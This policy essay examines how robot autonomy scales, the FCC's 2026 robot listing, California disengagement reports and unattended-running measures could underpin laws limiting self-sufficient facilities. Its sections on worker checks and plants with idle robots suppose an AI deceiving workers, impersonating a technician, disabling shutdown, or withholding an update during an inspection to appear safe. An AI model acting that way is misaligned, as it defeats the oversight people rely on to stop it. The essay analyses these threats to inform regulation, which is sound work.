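The Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) framework, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), scores human independence, mission complexity and environmental complexity separately instead of using a single number. An airport shuttle and a robotaxi can share an SAE level but would get very different scores for environmental complexity.

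Separate scores describe a machine better, but they don't settle where a regulator should put the threshold. Averaging them would be a mistake, because a factory that hardly needed people would get a lower autonomy score for its simple surroundings, even though those surroundings make it easier to do without people. Isaksson and Gamer think some industrial sites may reach level 4 or 5 before cars do, because mines and process plants are fenced off and the people inside have safety training. ABB sells automation to such sites, so it has a commercial interest in that forecast, but the reasoning seems right. A cap on physical autonomy should therefore use the score for human independence alone, and record the environment only to explain that score.

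*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) scores companies' AI agents from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including how reversible an agent's actions are and how closely people supervise it. A 3 on any dimension puts the agent in the highest risk tier, whatever its other scores. A system of several agents gets the tier of its riskiest agent.

The rule about the riskiest member would fail for robots that maintain each other. Suppose each of two robots can replace any part of the other but cannot reach its own back. An inspector who examined them one at a time would find that each needs outside help. Together they might need none for years, so the inspector would have to score the pair as well as each robot.

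TM Forum, an association of telecom companies, also uses separate scores. Its levels for networks run from 0 to 5, but an assessor divides the running of a network into tasks and scores each function within a task, such as gathering data, analyzing it, making a decision and carrying it out. This method is close to what Parasuraman and colleagues proposed, and the scores show which parts of the work people still do.

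The overall level depends heavily on which tasks are listed. Suppose a storm damages a radio mast, and the network's software detects the fault, reroutes calls and sends a work order to a technician. If the task ends with the work order, the software has done all of it. If the task ends when the mast works again, the technician's repair counts too, and the network gets a lower score. An operator that grades its own network has a reason to prefer the shorter list when a high level is good publicity, and the longer list when the law caps the level.

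### Trains and ships

The scales for rail and shipping depend partly on whether staff are aboard. Rail's main grades of automation run from 1 to 4. At grade 1, a driver runs the train while automatic systems guard against errors such as speeding. At grade 2, the train moves between stations by itself, but a driver stays in the cab. A grade 3 train, such as those on the Docklands Light Railway, has no driver but carries an attendant, and a grade 4 train needs no staff on board.

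The International Maritime Organization, the United Nations shipping agency, used four degrees when it reviewed how its rules would apply to autonomous ships. At degree 1, the ship has some automated processes and a crew ready to take control. At degree 2, people elsewhere control the ship but seafarers are on board. At degree 3, the ship is still controlled remotely but has no seafarers on board. At degree 4, the ship's systems make the decisions. The scale combines two separate questions, because the step from degree 2 to degree 3 removes the crew, while the step from 3 to 4 removes the remote operators. One Sea, an alliance of marine technology companies, describes its levels by how much attention people must give, using terms such as "eyes-on" and "hands-off". Isaksson and Gamer say that ABB strongly influenced One Sea's levels.

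Staff presence has a big advantage as a legal criterion because an inspector can check it by walking through the train or ship. It can also indicate how much a vehicle depends on human maintenance. Engineers on a cargo ship fix pumps and clean filters during the voyage, so a ship that crosses an ocean with nobody aboard must either go weeks without that work or do it itself. An empty metro train is much weaker evidence of independence, because it can return to a depot full of mechanics every night. Any rule based on presence would therefore need to specify how long staff must be away.

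### One chemical plant on three scales

Suppose a chemical plant makes solvents. When the temperature in the reactor drifts, a computer works out a correction, shows it to an operator in a distant office, and applies it unless the operator vetoes it within two minutes. Two technicians are on site, and every five days they clean a filter that would otherwise clog and stop production. The tanks hold enough raw material for three months.

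The reactor control is at level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale because the operator has limited time to veto its actions. On ABB's scale, the level is probably 3, since the operator is a fallback. Rail grades are not meant for chemical plants, but asking who is aboard works just as well for a building. The plant has attendants but nobody on site operating it, which corresponds to grade 3. Its survival time is at most five days.

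The owner could then change the plant in one of three ways. The figures below assume that the power stays on and nothing else breaks.

| Plant | Sheridan and Verplank | ABB | Rail grade | Survival time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As built | 6 | 3 | 3 | Up to 5 days |
| The computer must wait for the operator's approval | 5 | 3 | 3 | Until the first drift, perhaps hours |
| The technicians move to a nearby town and visit every five days | 6 | 3 | 4 | Up to 5 days |
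| A robot cleans the filter, and the technicians stay on site | 6 | 3 | 3 | Up to 3 months |

The approval rule changes the plant's grade only on the ten-level scale, and the technicians' move changes only the rail grade. The filter robot makes the biggest difference to how long the plant could last, but it doesn't change any of the three grades. Even if the robot adds to the scope of the plant's automated tasks, which is one of ABB's two dimensions, it would not raise the plant from level 3 to level 4, because a level 3 system already takes control in "certain situations" and the robot adds only one more.

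The rail grade could also mislead a regulator badly. A regulator who relied on it would single out the plant whose technicians live in town, although that plant would stop as soon as the original would. The plant with the robot would look safer because two people were standing in it.

### Maintenance, supply and construction

None of these scales has a grade for maintaining a facility, supplying it or building another one. TM Forum's scale comes closest to covering maintenance, because repairing faults is part of running a network, but it includes physical repairs only if they are on the list of tasks. The rail and maritime scales can show at most that nobody did maintenance on board during a trip.

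These scales cover supply only as something to manage. Mirsky's example of level 5 is farming software that plans planting, irrigation and harvesting, directs automated machinery, and communicates with supply chains without human oversight. It could presumably order a new axle for a tractor, but the level would be the same whether a person or a machine made, delivered and fitted the axle. The scales don't cover construction, even as something to manage. "Process engineering" in the title of ABB's 2020 article refers to designing plants, not building them.

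The four functions of Parasuraman and colleagues could fill part of this gap, because they aren't limited to making a plant's main product. An inspector could apply them to replacing a pump. A sensor might detect the wear and software diagnose it, while a manager approves the replacement and a fitter does it. The inspector could score deliveries of raw material and the construction of a second plant in the same way. The scores would then reflect the solvent plant's robot, because it takes over the physical part of a maintenance job. But the inspector would also need to record how often each job comes up, since a plant that needs a fitter once a week will stop much sooner than one that needs a fitter once every ten years.

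## Legal definitions based on capability and on dependence

A capability-based definition classifies a machine by what it can do, while a dependency-based definition classifies a machine or facility by which human work it still needs. For the solvent plant with the filter-cleaning robot, a capability-based law might restrict any robot that can remove a clogged filter, clean it and put it back. This law would apply to the robot before anyone bought it, even if it was later used in a school kitchen. A dependency-based law might restrict any plant that could run for more than 30 days after people stopped working. It would apply to the solvent plant only once the robot and a three-month stock of raw material allowed the plant to run past that limit.

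### What each kind of definition does well

A regulator can apply a capability-based definition before a company sells any copies of a new robot. An inspector tests a sample, as with type approval for cars, and one decision covers every copy. The inspector doesn't need to know who will buy the robots or what else the buyers own. Acting early is also cheaper. Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) argue in *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, a RAND paper, that robot designs and standards are still fairly easy to change because the industry is young, and that changing them will get harder as robots spread. A dependency-based rule usually applies to a facility that someone has already built, so if a regulator finds that the facility can run without people, the owner has to undo an investment.

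A definition based on dependence has the advantage of measuring what the safety argument is about, which is whether AI systems still need human labor. The self-sufficient AI population that Cotra and Lee discuss would not need it, whether its machines walked, rolled or were fixed to the floor. A company also could not avoid such a rule by changing the shape of its robots if the plant could still run without people.

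A dependency-based rule also leaves most useful robots unrestricted. A hospital with a hundred delivery robots could not last a month unaided, and neither could a household with a humanoid that cooks and cleans. Vermeer and colleagues point out that the abilities that make a robot useful to its owner also make it useful to an attacker, so any limit on ability has an economic cost. A dependency-based rule would let a company buy the best robots on the market as long as people still did some of the essential work. The company would bear a cost later, if robots could do that work more cheaply but it had to keep paying people to do it.

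But a dependency-based rule would also leave some dangerous robots unrestricted. In the worst case that Vermeer and colleagues describe, a hostile state or a misaligned AGI hijacks robots and vehicles on a large scale. Their example is an attack on the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach, which handle about a third of US container shipping capacity and have a million people living or working nearby. Such an attack might be over in a day, so robots and vehicles could carry it out even if they all needed human maintenance the following week. A government worried about hijacking would need other rules, whether or not it restricted self-sufficient robots.

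### The FCC's definition of an "advanced robotic device"

The United States already has a capability-based definition of a robot in force. Most electronic devices need authorization from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) before anyone may import, market or sell them in the country. On July 28, 2026, the FCC added "foreign-produced advanced robotic devices" to its Covered List of equipment that the government considers an unacceptable risk to national security. New models of listed equipment cannot get authorization. The FCC can't add to the list on its own initiative. A group of national security agencies convened by the White House had sent it a formal determination the day before, and the FCC's notice (2026) adopts the definitions in that document.

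Steptoe's *FCC Adds Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List*, a law firm's guide, sets out the definition clause by clause. A device has to meet every criterion:

| Criterion | What the device must do or have | Effect in a law on physical autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Movement | Move, navigate or avoid obstacles on the ground | Fixed machines escape |
| Distance | Operate at a distance from a human operator or supervisor, using commands, sensor data or both | A robot that a person steers all day counts |
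| Weight | Weigh more than 4.4 pounds, including any docking station | Very small robots escape |
| Sensor | Perceive its surroundings | A machine that blindly repeats one motion escapes |
| Connectivity | Connect to a network, with or without wires, at 200 kilobits per second or more in at least one direction | A robot that works offline escapes |
| Software | Use software, on board or elsewhere, that controls navigation or movement, perception, data collection or remote command | A robot whose AI runs in a data center counts |

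The definition excludes connected road vehicles of any weight, vehicles that run only on rails, drones, unmanned underwater vehicles, and medical devices such as surgical robots and powered wheelchairs. It also excludes fixed robots for industrial or medical use.

That last exclusion would defeat the purpose of a law on self-sufficiency. Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* concludes that robotic arms bolted to a factory floor should fall outside the definition. A factory whose only robots were such arms would therefore contain no advanced robotic devices, even if it could repair itself and build more arms. The exclusion also extends to gantry robots, which carry a tool along overhead beams, so a company might be able to service most of the machines in a hall without using any robot that meets the definition. The FCC has confirmed that robot vacuums and lawn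 mowers count if they meet the criteria, according to K&L Gates' *FCC Adds Foreign Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026). A cap on physical autonomy that used this definition could therefore apply to a robot vacuum but not to a factory that can copy itself.

The boundary of the exclusion is also uncertain. Emerson Alden of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, explains in *Did the FCC Just Ban Foreign Robots?* that an arm on a mobile base counts. Morrison Foerster warns that nominally fixed devices that an owner can reposition may need careful analysis.

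The agencies had aims other than limiting self-sufficiency, so none of this is a mistake on their part. In its notice, the FCC gives two reasons for the listing, a supply chain vulnerability and a cybersecurity risk to critical infrastructure. According to The Hacker News' *FCC Blocks New Foreign-Produced Robots and Power Inverters Over Cyber Risks* (2026), the determination supports these reasons by citing a researcher who could get camera feeds, microphone audio and floor plans from thousands of household robots. It also cites a flaw that let researchers take over several models from the Chinese company Unitree and that could spread from robot to robot over Bluetooth.

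The connectivity criterion makes sense for this purpose, since a remote attacker can't hijack a robot that has no network connection. For a law on self-sufficiency, it could be backwards, because an offline repair robot might keep a plant going just as well as a connected one, and nobody could send it a command to stop.

The word "foreign-produced" has even less to do with physical autonomy. A robot is exempt from the listing if its maker builds it in the United States and domestic parts make up more than 65% of the total cost of its components, a threshold that rises to 75% in 2029. Sidley's *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) concludes that coverage depends entirely on where the hardware comes from. Two humanoids with identical abilities could be treated differently because one had imported motors.

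Exemptions follow the same logic. The Department of War can approve a robot or a whole class of robots after reviewing the maker's ownership, suppliers and plan to move production to the United States. Steptoe's *FCC Conditional Approvals For Advanced Robots Show A Path Forward For Manufacturers* reports that the first approvals, in September 2026, went to lawn mowers from the Swedish company Husqvarna and warehouse robots from the Indian company ANSCER. Steptoe's *FCC Announces Further Covered List Conditional Approvals* (2026) reports more approvals by late October, including one for every automated guided vehicle made by a South Korean firm. The published conditions concern production plans and security vetting, not what the robots can do without people.

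### Lessons from the listing for a drafter

The form of the FCC's definition is more useful than its content. A laboratory can weigh a robot and measure its connection speed without learning anything about the customer. Morgan Lewis' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices and Power Inverters to Covered List* (2026) notes that, under the software criterion, a company doesn't necessarily avoid the definition by running the robot's control software in the cloud. A drafter could keep this structure and replace the criteria with ones about physical work, such as whether the robot can change its own battery or fit a new motor in another robot.

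Such a rule can also miss robots if it applies only to new models, as the listing does. The FCC (2026) says in its fact sheet that companies can keep importing and selling models it had already authorized. Alden reports that a company or research institution may also import up to 4,000 units of each new model for genuine testing and development. He supports the listing but finds this allowance far too generous, and the FCC has proposed cutting it to 40. A similar allowance in a law on self-sufficiency could let one site have 4,000 dexterous robots, perhaps enough to replace the staff of a large factory. Because the allowance applies to each model separately, a company could also import up to 4,000 units of a second model.

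Borrowing a legal definition can also cause disputes over whether its exceptions still apply. The agencies took their test for American-made goods from the federal purchasing rules, which generally waive the 65% requirement for goods sold off the shelf. Morrison Foerster treats the waiver as part of the FCC's test. Alden argues that the waiver applies only when the government buys something, and wants the FCC to confirm this. Borrowing a definition of autonomy from the driving levels or an industrial standard could lead to similar disputes over exceptions that made sense only in the original setting.

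### RAND's restrictions on combinations of abilities

Vermeer and colleagues are more concerned about robots that can move around freely, handle objects with dexterity, and carry enough computing power to run an AGI model. A hacked robot vacuum can do little damage because it has no hands, and a humanoid without a powerful computer is probably less useful to an attacker who wants to run an AGI model on it. A robot with all three abilities could do almost any physical job on its own, so millions of them might be "one software update or hack away" from working for an attacker.

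The FCC's definition doesn't mention dexterity or onboard computing, so it treats a four-legged robot with no arms the same as a humanoid with skilled hands. RAND's combination suits a law on self-sufficiency better, because a robot doing maintenance has to reach the broken machine and then handle its parts. Onboard computing matters less, since a robot controlled by a computer across the hall could replace a pump just as well, as long as the computer and the connection kept working.

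Vermeer and colleagues prefer to keep robots specialized. They borrow a cybersecurity principle called "least functionality", under which a designer includes only the features that a job requires. For example, a robot that never has to pick anything up would have no hands, and its motors would be only as fast and strong as its tasks require. Regulators would ask companies to justify any ability they wanted to add. This could slow the spread of robots that can do any maintenance job, but a plant might still become self-sufficient by using many specialized robots.

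They also suggest that a government could ban completely autonomous operations that manufacture, assemble and deliver hazardous materials, if the benefits didn't justify the extreme risks. Unlike their other restrictions, this one would apply to a whole chain of work. It is close to a dependency-based rule, since a person anywhere in the chain would take the operation outside the ban. That makes the ban easy to avoid, because a chemical company could automate everything else and employ one person to move drums from the filling line to the truck.

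Vermeer and colleagues doubt that broad bans on robots are desirable or feasible in most settings. They find few, if any, comprehensive "no regrets" options, restrictions that would reduce the risk without hurting economic competitiveness. Governments and companies would have to agree that a ban was worth its cost, and inspectors would have to enforce it across a huge number of machines. Some builders would break the law. Vermeer and colleagues also warn that legitimate manufacturers might satisfy the strict wording of a ban while defeating its purpose.

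Manufacturers could avoid a capability-based rule by changing where they put components or how they sell them. If a law banned the combination of mobility, dexterity and onboard computing, a manufacturer could move the computer into a cabinet by the wall. If the law limited dexterity, a manufacturer could sell the robot without a hand and let another company sell the hand. The FCC's listing partly allows this because, as Sidley points out, it doesn't cover components such as actuators sold on their own. These changes wouldn't help under a dependency-based rule, since the plant could run without people just as well once the owner had fitted the hands. The owner would have to keep some work that the plant really needed people for, or persuade an inspector that it had.

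### When needed workers act as a check

As in the fulfillment-center example, a plant can need people without being under their control. An AI system might run the solvent plant and email the two technicians their work orders, and they might never learn that no human manager was left. Even if they knew, they might keep working there for the good wages. Either way, the plant would comply with a law that only required it to be a human-dependent facility.

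An AI might also plan to depend on people only temporarily. *Ajeya Cotra on whether it's crazy that every AI company's safety plan is 'use AI to make AI safe'*, a summary of an interview with the 80,000 Hours podcast, describes how AIs that outperform top human experts at remote work could use human physical labor to build robots. The workers would then help end the dependence that the law relied on.

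This is a serious objection to treating dependence as a form of control, but dependence still has value. People who can refuse to work provide a check that a self-sufficient plant lacks, and Lee argues that they might also realize what they are making and report it. Refusal also doesn't rely on software, so if an AI disabled the plant's shutdown command, the filter would still clog within five days of the technicians' last visit. Vermeer and colleagues also point out that if robots had taken over much of the work of repairing infrastructure, the people needed to repair it after a large robot attack might be scarce.

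The check is stronger when fewer people would have to refuse for the plant to stop. Suppose the plant can keep running with any two people who know how to clean the filter. If only 12 people in the region have the skill, 11 must refuse for the plant to stop. If 500 have it, 499 must refuse. Suppose also that each person has a 90% chance of refusing, independently of the others. With 12 people, the chance that fewer than two agree to work is about 66%. With 500, about 50 will agree, and the plant is almost certain to keep running. The plant's survival time is the same in both cases because that measure assumes that everyone stops work at once.

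Real refusals wouldn't be independent. A union or a public warning might lead nearly everyone to refuse together, while a convincing lie might mean that nobody refused. Even so, judging by the arithmetic, a law probably should not treat all necessary work alike. A small group of workers has real power to stop a plant if their job takes years to learn, but very little if anyone could learn it in an afternoon.

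Lawmakers would also have to decide which workers count. An employee who only watches a screen shouldn't. Hands-on workers are harder to replace in secret than a technician who advises the plant by video. The technician might be necessary today, but an AI could learn to give the same advice, or could pretend to be the technician, without anyone on site noticing.

It is also hard to decide how to count people outside the plant. A crew that repairs power lines 200 miles away helps to keep the plant running, but it probably doesn't know that the plant exists and couldn't refuse to serve it without also cutting off the towns on the same line. The electric utility might be able to disconnect the plant alone, but someone there would need a reason to do it, and the plant would stop only if it had no generator of its own. It seems sensible to count the line crew when calculating the plant's survival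 time, but not when asking who could stop it.

A statute that relied on refusal as a safeguard would need to protect workers' ability to refuse. It could give technicians a legal right to know what the plant makes and who gives its orders, a right to stop work without losing their jobs, and a direct line to an inspector. These protections wouldn't help workers who were being threatened in secret, but they would make it harder to deceive workers. Inspectors could also check whether the plant respected these rights, as well as how many people were on the payroll.

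### Plants that own their workers' replacements

A plant might depend on people only because its owner hasn't yet assigned their work to its robots. Suppose a chemical plant employs technicians who do 300 hours of maintenance a week, and the owner buys 30 humanoid robots to move pallets. The robots' hands are good enough for maintenance, and the manufacturer sells maintenance software, but the owner hasn't installed it. If the technicians walked out, the plant would stop within a week, so it would comply with a rule that capped survival time at 30 days.

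The plant could stop complying overnight if the owner installed the software. If a robot takes twice as long as a person to do a repair but can work 100 hours a week, six of the 30 robots could do all the maintenance. The plant might then run until it used up its raw material or spare parts. It already had the potential to run independently before the update, because everything physical it needed was in the building. Vermeer and colleagues' warning about a single software update or hack concerns hijacked robots, but the phrase also applies to this plant.

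A strict reading of survival time might already cover a plant that needs a software update to run without people, since the term refers to how long a facility *could* run. If only an employee could install the update, the plant would stop when the employees left, but it might keep running if an AI system on site could download it. An inspector might test this by sending everyone away for a week. If the AI had no reason to install the update during the test, or had a reason to wait, the plant could stop and the inspector might wrongly conclude that it was safe.

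The FCC's parallel rule for power inverters contains wording that would help. Inverters turn direct current from sources such as solar panels into alternating current for the grid, and the FCC put foreign-produced ones on its list on the same day as robots. The original definition covered inverters that contained parts for remote communication or control, but the FCC revised it less than a month later, on August 20. According to Pillsbury, another law firm, the new version also covers inverters "designed, equipped, or configured to accept" such parts, so a company can't avoid the rule by leaving the part out and letting the customer add it. A law on physical autonomy could similarly count any job that a facility's machines are designed, equipped or configured to do, whether or not the owner uses them for it.

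This could restrict far too much. Manufacturers sell humanoids as machines that can do almost anything, so a bakery with two of them might count as able to maintain itself. A dependency-based definition would then lose its main advantage, which is that it leaves useful robots unrestricted. A narrower rule could count a job only if the same model of robot already did it somewhere and the site had enough robots to cover the hours. The bakery's two robots would probably fail one of those conditions. The chemical plant would meet both if another customer used the same robots to replace pumps. An inspector could check both conditions by reading the manufacturer's records and counting the robots on site.

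Even this narrower rule would miss robots that learned a job nobody had seen them do. It would also depend on manufacturers keeping honest records, which they have little reason to do unless the law requires it. A capability-based rule could help here even if it banned nothing. It could require manufacturers to test each new model before sale and report which maintenance jobs it can do, how fast, and with what extra parts or software. An inspector could then work out before the 30 robots arrived that six of them could replace the plant's technicians.

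## Intervention rates and unattended running time as measures

A regulator could measure how much a plant needs people by how often they step in, how much time they spend, how many machines each person looks after, or how long the machines run unattended. All four measures would be easy to write into a statute, and California collected the first from makers of self-driving cars for more than a decade. But each can improve a great deal while the plant still needs as many people as before.

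### Four ways to count human work

Suppose a warehouse has 1,000 robots that carry shelves. Now and then one gets stuck, and a worker in a control room looks through its cameras and tells it how to get free. The intervention rate is the number of times this happens per robot-hour. The other measures would use different records and have different gaps:

| Measure | What it counts | Who records it | What it leaves out |
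|---|---|---|---|
| Interventions per machine-hour, mile or unit of output | Times a person acts to keep a machine working | Control software or operators | How long each one takes, and whether the machine really needed it |
| Human minutes per machine-hour | Time people spend on the machines | Timesheets and control-room logs | Skill, time on standby, contractors' work elsewhere |
| Machines per operator | Machines running for each operator on duty | Staff rosters | Mechanics, cleaners and anyone else without the title of operator |
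| Unattended running time | Hours between the last person leaving and the next one arriving | Door records or an inspector | Remote work, and work done before and after the run |

Small choices about what to count can change the results. If the warehouse counts hours when robots are parked on their chargers, its intervention rate might halve without any robot getting stuck less often. The company also keeps nearly all the records. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, point out that the organization with the fullest data on a system often has an interest in the evaluation's outcome. They don't think this invalidates its figures, but they want it to be open about its definitions and methods.

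The number of machines per operator can also count people whom the machines don't need to run. *Order to Adopt*, the text of new rules from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), requires a company testing driverless cars to staff an emergency phone line and answer within 30 seconds. If everyone on that line went home, the company would be breaking the law, but its cars might be physically able to keep driving.

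### Why a falling rate can leave the staff unchanged

The number of people busy at any moment, on average, is:

operators needed = machines × interventions per machine-hour × hours per intervention

If each of the 1,000 robots needs help 0.1 times an hour, and each intervention takes three minutes (0.05 hours), an average of 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 5 robots will need help at any moment. Covering five desks, one for each of those robots, day and night takes 21 employees who each work 40 hours a week. If robots get stuck at random, more than ten will need help at the same moment a little over 1% of the time.

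Now suppose better software cuts the intervention rate to 0.01 an hour, and the company expands to 10,000 robots. It would still need five operators, even though it could truthfully report that the rate had fallen by 90%, that human minutes per robot-hour had dropped from 0.3 to 0.03, and that each operator now looked after 2,000 robots instead of 200.

The lower rate does change how long the robots would keep working if the operators walked out. At the old rate, half the robots would be stuck after about seven hours, assuming that a stuck robot stays stuck and doesn't block the others. At the new rate, that would take almost three days. The same five people could still stop the warehouse by refusing to work, but they would have to hold out ten times as long.

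Minutes of human work can mislead in the opposite direction. If a better screen let operators free a robot in 18 seconds instead of three minutes, the original warehouse would need a tenth of the labor. Each robot would still get stuck every ten hours on average, so the fleet would stop just as soon without its operators. A regulator therefore needs both the total hours of human work, which indicate how many people the company relies on, and the intervention rate per machine, which indicates how soon the robots would stop without them.

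### California's disengagement reports

From 2014, California required companies testing self-driving cars to report "disengagements" every year. The California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* defined a disengagement as switching off the autonomous mode because the technology had failed or because safety required a test driver to take over immediately. In a car with no driver, switching off the technology counted if safety required it. Companies had to describe the cause of each disengagement in plain language and say whether the car itself, a test driver, a remote operator or a passenger had initiated it. They also had to report each car's monthly mileage.

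In the year to November 2025, companies with testing permits drove more than nine million miles on the state's public roads. Consumer Watchdog's *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go*, a press release from an advocacy group, gives figures for three of them:

| Company | Test miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoox | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 |
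| Waymo | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 |
| Nuro | 157,561 | 244 | 646 |

Nuro's cars averaged 646 miles between disengagements, and Consumer Watchdog concludes from this that they could not go 700 miles without human intervention. But if disengagements came at random, about a third of the gaps between them would have been longer than 700 miles.

Zoox's figure is about three times as good as Waymo's and more than 90 times as good as Nuro's. These gaps are too large to be due to chance, but they don't show which company's cars needed people least. The California DMV states in *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026) that the reports "are not designed for comparative analysis across companies".

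One reason is that each company decided for itself which events met the definition of a disengagement, according to The Robot Report, a trade publication. A driver who grabs the wheel can't know what the car would have done next, so one company might report every such case while another reported only those it later judged dangerous.

Companies also tested different things in different places. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) notes that a company gathering data with a finished system will probably get a different rate from one trying out a new component. Lin and colleagues add that companies chose their own vehicles, routes and testing strategies. A company could improve its rate by moving its tests from a busy downtown to a quiet suburb.

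The reports also left out driving on private roads, driving in other states and, most importantly, commercial service under a deployment permit. A company's most mature cars could therefore drop out of the figures just as they became good enough for the company to sell rides in them. This may help explain why Waymo's miles per disengagement rose and then fell. Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019) gives about 11,000 miles for 2018, and Crowe's *Cruise, Waymo lead way in Calif. autonomous vehicle testing* (2021) gives 29,945 for 2020. The 2025 figure is a third lower than the 2020 figure. A change in what the company was testing seems a more likely cause than worse driving.

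A disengagement rate also depends on the person supervising. *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) describes an earlier survey of reports up to 2019. The survey found that cars disengaged on their own less often as they gained experience, but drivers still took over at a high rate, apparently because they didn't trust the technology. If a law used intervention rates to measure physical autonomy, a nervous operator who kept rescuing robots that would have freed themselves would make them seem less autonomous than they are.

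Claims Journal (2020), an insurance publication, reported that the companies themselves questioned the value of the data, but also that it was the only standardized public measure of the technology in the United States. A weak measure may be better than none when a regulator uses it to decide what to investigate. It is much less suitable as a legal threshold, because a company could then gain or lose the right to operate depending on how it reported its data.

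Under a cap on physical autonomy, a company would want to report many interventions, and could raise the number by telling its operators to step in at the slightest doubt.

### What California requires now

The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced rules that the state adopted on April 28, 2026. The rules replace disengagement reports with monthly reports on several kinds of event. The new reporting duties begin 120 days after the rules take effect, which would be late August 2026 if they took effect on the day of adoption.

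The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that disengagement reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights" because they included precautionary and routine takeovers. The old wording covered only failures and takeovers needed for safety, so the regulator read the rule more broadly than its text. It isn't surprising that companies also disagreed about what to report. The industry had opposed any expansion of disengagement reporting and asked for a different measure.

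When a test driver is in the car, the company now has to report each time the driver took over because of a malfunction that kept the system from driving reliably. It can't leave out a case just because a simulation suggests that nothing bad would have happened. Each report has to give the time, the cause and the location to four decimal places of latitude and longitude. These details should help address the complaint in *Autonomous Vehicle Benchmarking using Unbiased Metrics* (2020) that the old reports gave too little information about time and place to support comparisons between systems. But companies still decide what counts as a malfunction, so some of the old inconsistency will probably remain.

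Companies must report "vehicle immobilizations" of their driverless cars. An immobilization is a stop in an active traffic lane after which the car can't continue until someone retrieves it or drives it, at the scene or remotely. The report must state how many minutes the car was stopped, what the company tried first, and how the car was finally moved, for example by a tow truck or by a first responder driving it.

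This is the most useful of California's measures for a law on physical autonomy, because it records when a machine stopped and could not start again without a person. A factory could file a similar report, listing every stoppage that its machines didn't clear themselves, how long it lasted and what a person did to end it. The factory version would need a broader definition, because California counts a car as immobilized only if it is in a traffic lane, which excludes a car that parks at the curb and waits two days for a mechanic. The definition also seems to exclude a car that gets moving again after a remote worker gives it advice, although the report form lists a remote assistant's command as one way to clear the lane.

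Under the changes the DMV outlines, the reports on malfunctions, immobilizations and mileage also cover commercial service, which should close the largest gap in the old data. A company applying for a permit also has to describe how it tracks maintenance. But none of the monthly reports has to include the hours people spend repairing the cars.

### FANUC's factory and the 30-day figure

The best-known claim about unattended running time concerns FANUC, a Japanese maker of robots and factory controls. It practices "lights-out" manufacturing, in which machines work with nobody in the building. Machine Design's *Barely There* says "by one estimate" FANUC's factory builds 50 robots every 24 hours and can run untended for up to 30 days. In the same article, Jerry Perez, an executive at FANUC's American arm, describes robots making robots and motors.

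The 30-day figure is a trade magazine's estimate of the maximum, so a regulator shouldn't treat it as a measurement. The broader claim that FANUC's factory runs unattended is credible. Gary Zywiol, a vice president of FANUC's American robotics business, told Design World that the company turns off the heat and air conditioning as well as the lights, which would make sense if nobody was working there. FANUC also describes an automated warehouse that supplies metal workpieces to machining cells, where robots load and unload them.

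At 50 robots a day, the factory would build 1,500 robots in 30 days, so it would need to stock parts for all of them or take deliveries during the run. Before a run, someone presumably fills the warehouse, or at least unloads the trucks. Afterward, someone presumably replaces worn cutting tools, repairs whatever broke and ships the finished robots.

People may also be close by during a run. FANUC's headquarters is a large complex, and a 2010 Bloomberg Businessweek article, quoted in BLDGBLOG's *The Robot A-Z* (2010), described workers there. One hall could be empty for a month while there were engineers next door. Remote staff could also be watching it. Siemens, which sells software for such plants, says in *Lights-out factory* that people can oversee the work from a distance and step in when alerted.

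The human work needed before and after an unattended run can exceed the work the run replaces. Suppose a hall runs for 30 days with nobody inside, and then 40 people spend three eight-hour days servicing and restocking it, for a total of 960 hours. A second hall has one worker present around the clock for the same 30 days, or 720 hours. The first hall has an unattended running time of 30 days and the second has none, but the first uses a third more human labor.

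A statute that used this measure would therefore have to require a record of the human work before and after each run, including work by contractors and remote staff. It would also have to define what ends a run. If a guard walking through the hall ended a run, a company could keep its official figure below any limit by sending one in every evening. A better rule would count only people who touch the machines or their supplies, and would require a record of what they did.

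How long a factory can run unattended also depends on what it makes. Siemens says lights-out production is easiest when a factory makes large numbers of one simple product on a fixed schedule, and gets harder as products become more complex and varied. A factory that needs people every day to make 50 kinds of pump might run for weeks without them if it made only one. An inspector who watched it during ordinary production would underestimate how long it could run alone.

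### What a trial without interventions can prove

Suppose inspectors watch a machine for *n* hours and nobody has to intervene. The true intervention rate may still be above zero. If interventions occur at random with an average rate of *r* per hour, the probability of seeing none in *n* hours is e^(−*rn*). This probability is 5% when *rn* is the natural logarithm of 20, which is almost exactly 3. The inspectors can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/*n* per hour.

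For a run of 30 days, or 720 hours, without intervention, the limit is 3/720, or one intervention every 240 hours. The machine might therefore need a person every ten days on average, or it might never need one. The trial can't distinguish between these two possibilities.

Rarer needs for help take much longer to rule out. To show with the same confidence that a machine needs help less than once a year, inspectors would have to watch it for three years without seeing an intervention. Road safety researchers face the same problem on a larger scale. Lin and colleagues note that proving differences in severe crashes takes hundreds of millions of miles of driving.

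Inspectors could save time by watching 37 identical machines for 30 days, which adds up to about three machine-years. This works for random faults, such as a dropped part, but not for wear, because 37 new machines won't reveal a bearing that fails in its fifth year. A short trial can also miss maintenance needed at regular intervals. If every machine starts with a clean filter that clogs after 35 days, a 30-day trial will miss the problem even with a thousand machines.

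### One rare repair that stops everything

Averaging gives every minute of human work the same weight. Suppose the 1,000 warehouse robots recharge from a single electrical transformer, which fails about once every ten years and takes people 200 hours to replace. Spread over all the robot-hours in a decade, that is about 0.0001 minutes per robot-hour, compared with 0.3 minutes for freeing stuck robots. If new software let the robots free themselves, the company could report that it had eliminated more than 99.9% of the human work. But the next time the transformer failed, every robot would stop within a day or so and stay stopped until someone replaced the transformer.

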